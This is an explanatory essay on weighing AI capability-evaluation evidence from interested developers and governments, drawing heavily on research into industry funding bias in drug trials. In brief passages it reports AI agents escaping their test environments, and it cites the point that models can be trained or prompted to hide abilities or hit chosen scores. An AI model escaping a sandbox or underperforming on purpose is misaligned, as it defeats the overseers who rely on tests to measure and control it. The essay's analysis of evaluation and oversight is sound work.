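# How to weigh AI capability evidence from developers and governments with a stake in the result

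## Who supplies evidence about AI capabilities, and what each has at stake

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do, and its result is usually a success rate on a set of tasks. Companies that build models, governments and outside testing organisations all run these evaluations. One use of the results is to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which duties or prohibitions begin to apply to the model. For example, a threshold might be set for the ability to break into computer networks or to help a novice work with a pathogen.

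An adjudicator is whoever makes that decision, such as a court, a regulator, an expert panel, or perhaps one day a treaty body. It may run no tests of its own and have only a file of reports, which can conflict. For example, the developer may put the model below the threshold while an outside tester puts it above, and a foreign government may claim to hold evidence that it cannot share. Most of those who supply the reports are interested parties, meaning that they gain or lose by what the adjudicator finds. It is hard to decide how much that stake should count against what they report.

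### Who decides today

In the public record to the end of November 2026, no treaty in force sets a capability threshold for AI models. The closest to a general AI treaty is a framework convention that the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first binding treaty on AI's consistency with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Those subjects are separate from model capability, and the convention is not in force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatures and one ratification, by the European Union. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to a Cambridge law article of the same title.

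Other talks are further from agreement. More than 120 countries met in Geneva in November 2026 to negotiate over autonomous weapons, and nearly 100 pushed for binding rules soon. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the forum can act only if every member agrees. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), the outcome was two more years of work on proposals that could end up optional. After meeting Xi Jinping that month, President Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

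The European Commission is the best working example of a public decision-maker. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Office may evaluate a model itself when the information it has gathered from the provider is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risk across the Union, in particular after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel.

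The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access under this power to extend to every level that the provider's own employees have, including source code, the model's trained parameters and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of what the evaluators do. The provider can object to an expert the Commission appoints, and it gets at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before any fine. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding before opening proceedings.

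The Commission would have to judge compliance and systemic risk from much the same evidence it would use for the slightly different question of whether a model has crossed a threshold. Although its formal access is nearly unlimited, it has so far relied on written questions, so in its first months it worked largely from what developers told it. The first formal requests went out in late August 2026, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told reporters in Lisbon that the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about agents that had escaped their test environments. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes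 com IA* (2026) also reports her admission that the Commission learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies themselves do not always know what their agents are doing.

The AI Act may also not apply before release, when a threshold decision is most useful, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Specialists therefore think the Act does not cover the escapes, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, but a Commission official thinks it can apply once an escape affects the EU market.

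### How a capability evaluation is made

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, is an evaluator's own account of how testing is done. It dates from before February 2025, and the models have changed a great deal since. The sequence of steps it describes is still a fair guide, and whoever runs the test has a choice to make at each one.

1. The evaluators pick a risk and write tasks for it. They start from an account of how some ability could lead to harm. Testing the harmful act itself is often too dangerous, so they use a stand-in. In cyber work a common one is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to find an item hidden in a target computer system. The Institute found that scores vary greatly between areas of cyber work, so the choice of areas can move the average a long way.
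2. They build the harness, which is the software around the model during a test. It sets the model's tools, memory, time and number of attempts.
3. They work on elicitation: getting the model to show its full ability through better prompts, adjusted settings, further training or ways round its safeguards. Too little of this understates what the model can do, and the Institute conceded that it was some way from reaching the ceiling that a motivated attacker could reach. An error in the other direction is possible too. Evaluators who tune the model on the same tasks that they test it on will overstate its ability, so careful ones keep two separate sets.
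4. They decide how many attempts count. Take a model that solves any given task on 20% of its tries. With one attempt per task it scores about 20%. With five attempts, and any success counting, it scores about 67% (1 − 0.8^5). If instead it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the rest, the extra attempts add nothing, and a bare success rate does not reveal which of these models is on the bench.
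5. They score the answers. Some tasks have an answer that a program can check. Open-ended ones need a human expert, or another language model working from a marking guide, and somebody has to settle how generous the guide is.
6. They choose a baseline, either people or earlier models. If people, then experts or novices, with or without the internet, for an hour or a week?
7. They compare the result with the threshold. The Institute's aim is to define in advance which results would count as above it. Where nobody has done so, the evaluator decides afterwards whether 43% means "approaching" or "crossed".
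8. They decide what to publish. KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that no common standard governs what goes into these reports, and that the "system cards" that developers issue with new models can be scant on how the results came about.

The question of when to stop arises in all eight. The Institute works in tiers. A light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including quality checks, and gives the Institute low confidence that it has found the most the model can do. The deepest tier, with full expert probing and sometimes trials on human volunteers, takes several weeks.

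These choices need not be dishonest, and most can be defended within some range, but a low score is easier to produce than a high one. A tester who wants a low score can do less, by allowing fewer attempts, using a plain harness, or testing for a week instead of a month. A high score takes either work or contaminated tasks. Outsiders can therefore have no way to tell a hurried evaluation from a self-serving low one.

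### Which way each supplier is pulled

| Supplier | What it has at stake | Likely pull on the reported capability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that wants to release a model | A finding above the threshold brings duties, delay or a ban | Down |
| The same developer, facing customers and investors | Sales and funding depend on the model looking strong | Up |
| The developer's home government | The national lead in AI, or a policy of controlling it | Down if it wants its companies unhindered, up if it is arguing for controls |
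| Rival government | Restrictions on a competitor would help its own industry | Up for the competitor's models, down for its own |
| Paid evaluator | Repeat business and continued access | Towards what the client wants, which before a release is usually down |

Before a release decision, it is probably right to assume by default that a developer's self-report (an evaluation result that it produces and publishes about its own model) will play down danger. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues say their main worry about self-testing is this conflict of interest, especially where the results inform regulation. They also note that people can train or prompt a model to hide a particular ability, or to hit a chosen score.

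The same skill often makes a model both dangerous and commercially valuable. For example, a developer may describe a model's ability to find software flaws as a threat in one document and market it as a security product in another. The same company could report a high figure at a product launch, after giving the model extensive tooling and many attempts, and a low one in its safety report, after giving it basic tools and a single attempt. Both could be accurate. An adjudicator who knows only that the developer produced a figure can't tell much about whether it leans high or low, and has to ask how a different result would have affected the company.

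Governments also have a stake in the results. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has made winning the AI race against China a top priority. A finding that halted an American model would conflict with that policy. The article also reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. An alarming finding helps him make the case for it, and he cited his own government's AI Security Institute when he warned Parliament that capabilities could outrun human control. The Institute's employer would therefore prefer some results to others, but this isn't evidence that its staff shade their results.

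Thurnherr and colleagues point out that a paid evaluator that depends on repeat business from the companies it tests has a reason to keep them happy. The consultancy Accenture now has evaluators embedded at Anthropic and, under a separate business relationship, promotes Anthropic's tools to companies. A strictly independent test comes from a body that neither gains nor loses by the result and controls its own method and publication, and nobody in the table meets that standard.

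### Three things an adjudicator can do about an interest

The common advice to take evidence from interested parties "with a grain of salt" treats three different operations as one. A hypothetical case shows how much the difference can matter.

Suppose the threshold is a 45% success rate. The developer tested its model on 84 tasks and reports 30%. An independent tester had time for only 25 tasks and reports 54%. From chance alone, the standard error (roughly, the typical gap between a measured rate and the true one) is 5 percentage points for the developer's figure and 10 for the tester's. An adjudicator who ignored who produced each figure would weight each by one over its squared standard error. The developer's figure would get 80% of the weight and the tester's 20%, and the combined estimate would be about 35%, 10 points below the threshold.

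Discounting means giving evidence less weight than its stated precision would justify. Suppose the adjudicator thinks the developer's interest could have shifted its figure by about 10 points in either direction. Adding that uncertainty to the sampling error (25 + 100 = 125, in squared points) reduces the developer's share of the weight to 44%. The estimate rises to 43%, still just below.

Correcting a result means changing the figure itself. If the adjudicator believes that the developer's interest lowered the result by 15 points, 30% becomes 45%. With the figure's weight unchanged, the combined estimate is 47%, which is above the threshold. When the size of the correction is uncertain, the adjudicator should also lower the figure's weight, and the combined estimate becomes 50%.

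Excluding the developer's report leaves 54%, on the strength of 25 tasks.

The same evidence can therefore lead to different conclusions depending on whether it is discounted, corrected or excluded. Discounting can only move the estimate towards other evidence. If the developer's report is the only evidence, discounting leaves the estimate at 30% with a wider margin around it. Correcting can do more, but it requires knowing the direction of the bias and having some idea of its size. The developer's mixed motives make the direction hard to determine, and correcting the wrong way makes the estimate worse than leaving it alone. Exclusion is the hardest to game, but it often loses the most information because, as Thurnherr and colleagues observe, much of the expertise and data sits in private companies.

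The Commission's rules combine excluding evaluators who have a stake in the result with penalties for misleading evidence. When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources the expert shares with the provider. It must also consider the expert's contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months, though a contract does not automatically disqualify the expert. These checks apply to the people who run the test. The provider's own documents still go into the file, and the provider can be fined if they are misleading.

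There are four main views on how an adjudicator should weigh evidence from a party with a stake in the result. The first is that the adjudicator should discount a result according to who paid for it, because studies tend to favour their funders. The second is that the adjudicator should judge only the method, using the eight steps above, because a good test is good whoever ran it. The third gives more weight to a statement that harms the party making it and less to one that helps that party. The fourth and strictest view counts a result only if the testers lodged their plan with an outside body before they knew the outcome and someone else can repeat the test.

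## The case for discounting evidence because of who paid for it

The best evidence for discounting evidence by funder comes from medicine, where companies routinely test their own products. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, cites an estimate that industry pays for 70% of clinical trials. Since the mid-1990s researchers have published hundreds of studies of industry's influence on such trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Most look for a funding effect, a tendency of studies to favour whoever paid for them.

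### Seeing a bias before finding its cause

Cochrane, an international network that pools the results of medical trials, gives its reviewers a checklist for judging how far to trust each trial. The items concern method, such as how the investigators assigned patients to treatments and whether patients and doctors knew who was getting which drug. In 2013 Lisa Bero, who studies bias in drug research, argued that the checklist should also ask who paid for the trial.

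Bero argues that funding is a source of bias because a bias is an error that repeatedly pushes results in the same direction, and results lean towards the sponsor across many trials, including trials that pass the existing checks. In *Taming the Beast*, she gives the example of statins, which lower cholesterol. In trials that compared one statin with another, the sponsor's drug tended to come out ahead. If drug A wins when A's maker pays and drug B wins when B's maker pays, they can't both be better for the same patients. A reader can therefore know that something has gone wrong in at least one set of trials without having found a flaw in any of them.

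Opponents of the proposal argued that a sponsor can distort a trial only through something it does, such as hiding data, so reviewers should look for those mechanisms and rate them directly. Bero replied that this would work only if reviewers could identify every mechanism, measure it perfectly and account for it in the pooled result. Her slides list five points at which bias can enter: the question, the population, the methods, the conduct of the trial and publication. A sponsor that compares its new drug with too weak a dose of an old one has biased the question, even if it then runs the trial flawlessly.

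Bias at the publication stage is even harder to see from a single paper. Bero and two colleagues reviewed 33 successful applications for new drugs in the United States from 2001 and 2002, which contained 164 trials. Of the 179 primary outcomes in the applications (the main measures by which a trial is meant to be judged), 41 did not appear in any published paper. The papers also included 17 outcomes that were not in the applications, and 15 of those favoured the drug.

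Some effects of funding will overlap with existing checklist items, such as selective reporting (publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show). Bero accepted the overlap because, she argued, risks of bias aren't mutually exclusive. She also held that funding can bias a body of evidence even when industry paid for every study in it. The same could happen with evidence about AI models, since an adjudicator who has only developers' reports has no independent results that could reveal a bias.

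Cochrane did not adopt the proposal. Sterne (2013) had replied in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* that industry trials tend to be the work of highly skilled professionals. The five items of the revised checklist, listed in *The Cochrane risk of bias assessment tool 2 (RoB 2)*, do not include funding. *Evaluation of the Cochrane tool for assessing risk of bias* records a similar request from researchers besides Bero to add conflicts of interest. Some reviewers still mark trials down for industry ties. The protocol in *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19* rates a trial at high risk of "for-profit bias" if industry sponsored it or if any author has an industry affiliation.

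A reader who sees a "high risk" label knows to be careful, but not how careful to be or how far the true result might be from the reported one.

### What a risk ratio of 1.27 means

In 2017, Andreas Lundh, Bero and three colleagues measured how much industry-sponsored studies favor their sponsors. Their Cochrane review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, drew on 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies.

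| Industry-sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

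A risk ratio compares how often something happens in two groups. If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies find that the treatment works, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies do. The ratio is based on the number of favourable results, however strong or weak they were, so it does not mean that drugs look 27% more effective in industry's trials. Nineteen of the papers reported on effect sizes, but in forms too different to pool.

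If funding caused the whole gap, the ratio means that 27 of every 127 favourable industry results, or about 21% rather than 27%, would not have been favourable under another funder. The other 100 would still have been favourable, so a reader who excluded all 127 would lose far more good evidence than bad. Funding may not have caused the whole gap, though. Companies may prefer to test drugs they already have reason to think work, in which case some of the extra favourable results are true.

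Lundh and colleagues also compared industry-sponsored studies with the rest on the standard checks for bias. They found no difference in randomisation, concealment of the next patient's assignment, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes. Industry-sponsored studies were better at blinding, which keeps people from knowing who received which treatment. A reviewer who relied on these checks would have rated industry-sponsored studies at least as highly as the rest, even though their results tended to favour the sponsor. Lundh and colleagues conclude that there is an industry bias that standard assessments cannot explain.

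I would put this a little more weakly than the reviewers do, because ruling out the known mechanisms leaves two possible explanations, an unknown bias and better drugs, and we can't tell which is right from the pooled figures.

Cochrane graded the evidence as moderate quality for efficacy results and low quality for conclusions. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects*, a later pooled analysis of 2,725 trials, found only a small average difference in effect size between trials with and without commercial funding, and could not rule out no difference.

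The reviewers also had a stake. Bero had taken a public position four years earlier, and the team had written some of the studies it pooled. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) quotes her acknowledging that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

The gap between results and conclusions is easier to act on. If conclusions match results in 90 of 100 independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 means they match in about 75 of 100 industry-funded ones. Bero's slides give a starker example from 124 meta-analyses (pooled analyses of trials) of drugs for high blood pressure. Those with financial ties to a single drug company had about the same odds of favourable results as the others (odds ratio 0.99), but about five times the odds of a favourable conclusion. An adjudicator can respond with almost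 no effort by using a developer's success rates and setting aside its opinion of what they imply.

### The same two drugs under different sponsors

To find out whether companies simply test better drugs, Oostrom compared trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsorship. She used 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, all randomised and double-blind, with a total of 1,215 arms (groups of patients on the same treatment). She counted an arm as sponsored if the drug's manufacturer or marketer had funded the trial or had certain other ties to it, such as employing one of the authors.

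For example, Wyeth, which made Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared it with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. Effexor also did better in one of three trials of the same drugs that had other funding. Three trials are too few for this comparison to prove much by itself.

Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine provide a second example. In trials where the drug's maker was involved, 47% of patients on the drug responded, against 31% on placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. In trials without the maker, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The sponsorship effect is the difference between the gaps, 14 points. Comparing gaps removes the effect of anything that raises or lowers response rates equally in both arms of a trial, such as patients who are easier to treat.

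Oostrom's main estimate pools all the pairs in a regression:

efficacy = α + β × sponsored + γ × controls + G + error

Efficacy is how much better an arm did than the placebo or the weakest arm, in standard deviations. "Sponsored" is 1 if the arm was sponsored and 0 if not, and the controls are the year of publication and the rating scale. G is a separate constant for each drug within each pair, so β, the sponsorship effect, comes only from comparing a drug's results against the same rival with and without sponsorship.

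Oostrom estimates that sponsorship raised an arm's advantage by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the average advantage of 0.35. When Oostrom gave larger trials more weight, the estimate fell to 0.10, still clearly above zero. Sponsored arms were also 10 percentage points more likely to show a statistically significant advantage, from a base of 24%.

She also found that companies test more effective drugs, and that they choose weaker rivals to test them against. Both raise the share of favourable results in a simple count like Cochrane's. Only the weak rivals make a drug look better than it is, so the raw ratio reflects good judgement about which drugs to test as well as bias.

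#### Where the effect comes from

A sponsor could influence the trial itself or what happens to its results afterwards. Oostrom found little sign of influence on the trials themselves. Controlling for dose, length, enrolment, dropouts and the patients' age, sex and severity of illness lowered the estimate only from 0.17 to 0.16. But she could not observe some things, such as how closely the investigators monitored patients during treatment.

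The evidence on publication is stronger. She had data on 77 unpublished trials. Among sponsored trial arms, a one-standard-deviation increase in efficacy was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication. Among unsponsored arms, the difference was 3 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

How much of the sponsorship effect this explains depends on how many trials are missing. Adding the known unpublished trials to Oostrom's sample shrinks the effect by 20%. But of 163 relevant trials in the US registry from 2006 to 2010, only 23% had results in her sample, which suggests there are about four trials for every one she could see. If that ratio applies only to the unpublished trials, the effect shrinks by about 50%. If it applies to the whole sample, and the missing trials resemble the known unpublished ones, the effect shrinks by about 90%.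 Oostrom calls this a back-of-the-envelope exercise. The two larger estimates rest on assumptions rather than data, though she has good reason to think that many trials are missing.

Selective publication would also explain why the standard checks find so little. A checklist can only examine a trial that somebody has published.

#### What changed with pre-registration

Pre-registration means filing the test plan with an outside body before the results are known. From 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish trials that had not been pre-registered. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. The effect was 0.19 in unregistered trials and roughly zero in registered ones, but this comparison is less reliable because only 12% of her sample was registered and the difference is significant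 only at the 10% level.

Registration may not explain the whole fall. Norms about openness were changing anyway, and a 2007 US law required many trials to report their results. But the fall is still a problem for any fixed penalty on industry evidence. A reader who subtracted 0.22 from a sponsored result in a recent, registered trial would probably overcorrect by a wide margin.

### Companies that grade their own models

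The funding effect also appears in nutrition research. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, describes an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27 for drug studies corresponds to odds about 1.7 times higher if half of independent studies are favourable. The size of the effect differs so much between the two fields that nobody should apply a number from either one to AI.

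Critics of AI companies make the argument without quantifying the bias. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told a workshop on outside testing in October 2024 that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker, a technology-policy blog. She said that this can bias the evaluations, and that the results may not generalise beyond the setting where the company obtained them.

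Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, say more bluntly that AI companies "cannot credibly grade their own homework". They grant that developers' self-evaluations are often sophisticated and open about their methods, but think this can't solve the problem because the evaluator and the evaluated are still the same entity. This is close to Bero's position, but Bero could point to thousands of trials, while Goldfarb and colleagues argue from the conflict of interest itself and don't measure how biased developers' results are.

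People who favor discounting developers' evidence compare AI developers to drug companies, which cannot approve their own drugs. But drug companies do run their own trials, and regulators approve drugs largely based on those trials. The comparison is therefore a good argument for an independent adjudicator, but it doesn't settle how much weight that adjudicator should give to the company's own tests.

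The paper also needs discounting by its own standard. All five authors list an affiliation with Forum AI, which builds the kind of independent evaluation they call necessary. The evidence that Forum AI's method works comes from the company itself, and it concerns AI answers about the news rather than dangerous capabilities.

### An interest that can point both ways

Oostrom could measure the sponsorship effect because she knew that each sponsor wanted its own drug to win. She estimated the effect at 83% of the average advantage in comparisons where industry had funded every trial, and 39% where some trials had no industry sponsor. She attributes the difference to rival companies pushing results in opposite directions.

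Even in medicine, the rule that industry exaggerates is too crude, because a sponsor sometimes gains from a low result. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, funded a trial of the herbal remedy St John's wort and concluded that it did not work for major depression. Critics complained that the patients were too seriously ill for a fair test. Anyone who knew what Pfizer sold could still have worked out that it stood to gain from a low result.

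Discounting an AI developer's evidence is harder than discounting a drug company's, because the developer has mixed motives. The evidence on drug company funding still applies fairly well to the scores in a product launch, where the developer gains from a strong result, as a drug company does when it reports efficacy.

A danger score is more like a drug's side effect than its benefit, because the company would prefer not to find it. The Cochrane review had only four papers on harms, and its confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, which is compatible with a large lean towards the sponsor, no lean, or a lean the other way. The best-known evidence for the funding effect therefore provides little information about the kind of result that a capability threshold depends on.

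There is some reason to expect funding to bias findings about harm more than findings about efficacy. A careless drug trial tends to blur the difference between treatments, which works against a sponsor hoping to show a benefit, but a careless search for side effects tends to miss them, which suits the sponsor. Weak elicitation likewise produces the low danger score that a developer may want before a release. This argument rests only on how the tests work, so it can't be used to calculate how much to add to a developer's score.

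Another result in Bero's slides should make an adjudicator wary of guessing an adjustment. She and two colleagues added unpublished trial data from the US drug regulator to 41 meta-analyses. The drug looked more effective in 19 of them and less effective in another 19, with no change in three. A reader who knew only that the published record was incomplete could not have known which way to adjust any particular estimate.

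The evidence from drug trials therefore supports discounting a developer's danger score much better than it supports correcting it. In the earlier hypothetical case, that evidence gives the adjudicator grounds to treat the developer's score of 30% as less reliable than its sampling error implies, but no grounds to add 15 points to it, the step that took the combined estimate over the threshold.

Selective publication applies more directly here, because it can shift results in whichever direction the company prefers. A developer that has run the same test with a plain harness and an elaborate one can publish either score. An adjudicator who suspects this can ask for a list of every run without having to guess the motive.

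## The case for judging the method and not the source

Asking for every run means treating a developer's stake in the result as a reason to check its evidence more closely, not to believe it less. In 2013 Jonathan Sterne, a medical statistician at the University of Bristol, argued that reviewers of drug trials should treat industry funding the same way. He opposed Bero's proposal to add funding to Cochrane's checklist. He agreed with her that conflicts of interest are a huge problem in medical research and that reviewers handle them badly, but disagreed about where in the process they do harm.

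Sterne saw little evidence that flawed methods or fraud are more common in drug companies' trials than in other people's. He noted that companies' skilled staff also tend to follow detailed written procedures. He argued that the problems come mainly from companies leaving out single outcomes or whole studies, and from their choice of what to compare their drug with.

Neither fault makes a trial's published result inaccurate. Suppose a company runs ten trials and publishes the six that went well. All six papers may be accurate, but a reviewer who treats their average as the average of all ten will be wrong. Sterne therefore wanted reviewers to attach the warning to the pooled estimate rather than the individual trials, as he would have done with the flu drug Tamiflu. He thought readers should know when most of the evidence on a drug comes from its maker, and that reviewers might then need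 to search harder for missing results and look closely at what the drug was compared with. He did not think the source alone was a reason to dismiss the evidence.

This approach works better for a reviewer with many trials than for an adjudicator with one report. Suppose a model's true success rate is 40%, and its developer tests it three times on fresh sets of 84 tasks and publishes the lowest score. Each run is sound, but the lowest of the three will on average be about 35 or 36%. Someone who sees only that score has a biased result from a sound test. Sterne's remedy is to find the other two runs, and until somebody does, there is a case for discounting the published score.

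### What the Vioxx trial measured

Sterne's main example is Vioxx, a painkiller made by Merck. It was one of the COX-2 inhibitors, a new class of drugs that their makers marketed as relieving arthritis pain without the stomach damage that older anti-inflammatory drugs can cause. Merck paid for the VIGOR trial, which compared Vioxx with naproxen, one of the older drugs. Of the paper's 13 principal authors, 11 had financial ties to Merck and the other two worked there. A reader who judged the paper by its source would have rejected it.

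That reader would have missed evidence, which Sterne considers unequivocal, that Vioxx was easier on the stomach. The reader would also have missed a warning, because heart attacks were five times as common on Vioxx as on naproxen (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 14.5). The authors wrote that this was consistent with a theory that naproxen protects the heart and Vioxx does not.

A comparison between two drugs can't show which one changed the risk. For Vioxx to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks (1 − 1/5), or 41% if the true ratio was at the bottom of the interval. In 2001 Merck was still issuing press releases describing Vioxx's heart safety as favourable. It withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial found an increased cardiovascular risk. By then an estimated 80 million people had taken it. A pooled analysis in 2006 linked COX-2 inhibitors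 to a moderate increase in heart attacks and similar events, but found no such increase with high-dose naproxen.

Sterne concludes that the results had been in plain view and that Merck's interests had probably influenced the choice of comparator. The 2006 analysis complicates the second point, because it also found an increased risk with high doses of ibuprofen and diclofenac, two other older drugs. If Merck had picked either of those, the gap in heart attacks might have been much smaller, and there might have been no warning. Although choosing naproxen allowed a misleading explanation of the heart attacks, it may also have been the comparator most likely to reveal them.

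An AI developer makes the same kind of choice when it picks a baseline. If novices complete 40% of the steps in a laboratory exercise with the new model, 38% with last year's model and 15% with only a search engine, the developer can accurately report either that the model is almost no improvement over existing tools or that it more than doubles what a novice can do. An adjudicator has to work out which comparison the threshold refers to, and can do that without knowing who paid for the test.

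### How far commercial trials differ from others on the same question

If Sterne is right, published industry trials should agree fairly well with other trials of the same treatment. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* by pooling eight earlier studies, which covered 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials.

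Their measure is a ratio of odds ratios. An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome, such as a relapse, with and without the treatment, and a figure below 1 means the treatment helps. The ratio of odds ratios is the odds ratio from commercially funded trials divided by the odds ratio from other trials. A result of 1 means both groups of trials show the same effect, and a result below 1 means the commercially funded trials make the treatment look better.

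For example, suppose 40% of patients relapse on placebo and the independent trials find an odds ratio of 0.70. About 32% then relapse on the drug, a benefit of 8 percentage points. With a ratio of odds ratios of 0.88, the commercial trials would find an odds ratio of 0.62 instead. The relapse rate on the drug would then appear to be 29%, and the benefit 11 points.

| What the researchers compared | Ratio of odds ratios | 95% confidence interval |
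|---|---|---|
| All eight studies | 0.95 | 0.85 to 1.06 |
| Studies of commercial funding as such | 1.06 | 0.95 to 1.17 |
| Studies of the risk that the funder influenced the trial | 0.88 | 0.79 to 0.97 |
| COMFIT consortium, preliminary | 0.90 | 0.84 to 0.96 |

The second and third rows suggest that company funding has little effect on a trial's result unless the company is also involved in the trial. Nejstgaard and her co-authors planned this comparison in advance, and the difference between the two rows is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02). But they grouped eight studies by what each set out to examine, rather than grouping the trials by what the funder did, so some other difference between the studies could explain the gap. They call for the finding to be confirmed, and still advise caution with commercially funded trials, especially where the funder had direct influence.

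The confirmation may come from COMFIT, a consortium that has merged the data behind 17 such studies. Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe its database of 554 meta-analyses and 4,936 trials in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. They label the 0.90 in the table preliminary, and it comes from the largest of the 17 studies, which contributed about a fifth of the data. The consortium does not appear to have published its main analysis. If the 0.90 holds up, it will count against the method-only view, because it concerns commercial funding in general, where the 2023 review found no exaggeration.

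#### Why the Cochrane review can also be right

This small average difference is largely compatible with the 2017 Cochrane review, which found favourable results 1.27 times as common in industry studies, because Cochrane counted favourable results while Nejstgaard measured the size of effects. A slight increase in the measured effect can make many trials statistically significant. If the drug in the example above were tested in trials with about 265 patients in each arm, roughly half of the trials would find a significant benefit. With a ratio of odds ratios of 0.95, a difference hardly noticeable in any one trial, about 61% would. That is a risk ratio of 1.22, close to Cochrane's figure.

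Cochrane's count also reflects companies' choices of which drugs to test and which rivals to test them against. Nejstgaard compared trials within the same meta-analysis, which removes much of both effects. It also removes much of what Sterne complained about, since trials in one meta-analysis tend to address the same question and unpublished trials are left out. A ratio near 1 is therefore good evidence that published industry trials are about as accurate as other trials on the questions they test, but not that companies chose the right questions or published all their results.

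An average over many fields can also hide large differences between them. Oostrom, who also compared like with like, found a sponsorship effect in psychiatric drugs half as large as the average drug's advantage.

The same pattern of good methods and favourable results appears in the leading journals. *Comparing the Clinical Trial Characteristics of Industry-Funded Trials and Non Industry-Funded Trials* (Hughes, Van Bakel and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,533 randomised trials from three of them. Industry-funded trials were more often double-blind, and their investigators posted results on the public registry far more often (78% against 41%). The main result was positive in 82% of industry-funded trials, against 54% of the others. Industry-funded trials also more often used placebos and surrogate outcomes, which are stand-ins, such as a blood test, measured in place of what matters to the patient.

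Hughes and colleagues conclude that readers should judge a trial by its rigour and not by its funder. An accompanying commentary, *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* (Lima, Agarwal and Guyatt, 2024), attributes the surplus of positive results to weak comparators, selective publication and "spin", meaning conclusions rosier than the data. It advises readers to rely on a study's methods and results and ignore its authors' interpretation. Bero's side looks at much the same figures and infers a bias that the checks miss. Part of the dispute is over whether "method" includes the choice of question. If it does, a careful judge of method would catch much of what Bero worries about.

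### Doctors who marked down good trials

Readers who know who funded a study may discount its results too much. Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012), in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, showed 269 American doctors short summaries of trials of three fictional drugs. The summaries varied in the rigour of the trial (high, medium or low) and in whether they named a drug company, the US government's National Institutes of Health (NIH) or no one as the funder.

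The doctors recognised good methods, but they also marked trials down for industry funding, and did so about equally whether the trial was rigorous or poor. Industry funding put them off nearly as much as poor methods did. According to MDedge's *Just Say No to Industry-Sponsored Studies?*, they were 36% less likely to prescribe a drug after a low-rigour trial than after a medium-rigour one, and 32% less likely after an industry-funded trial than after one with no stated funder.

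This concerned the researchers, who thought that rigour should be a primary determinant of a trial's credibility and that disclosure of funding should not (Darrow, 2012, *When Do Doctors Discount Clinical Trial Results?*). Jeffrey Drazen, editor of the journal that published the experiment, also questioned whether the distrust was justified. He pointed out that investigators with NIH money have promotion and recognition at stake, so they too have reasons to want a striking result (BioCentury, *NEJM editor trial design should influence practice not funding*).

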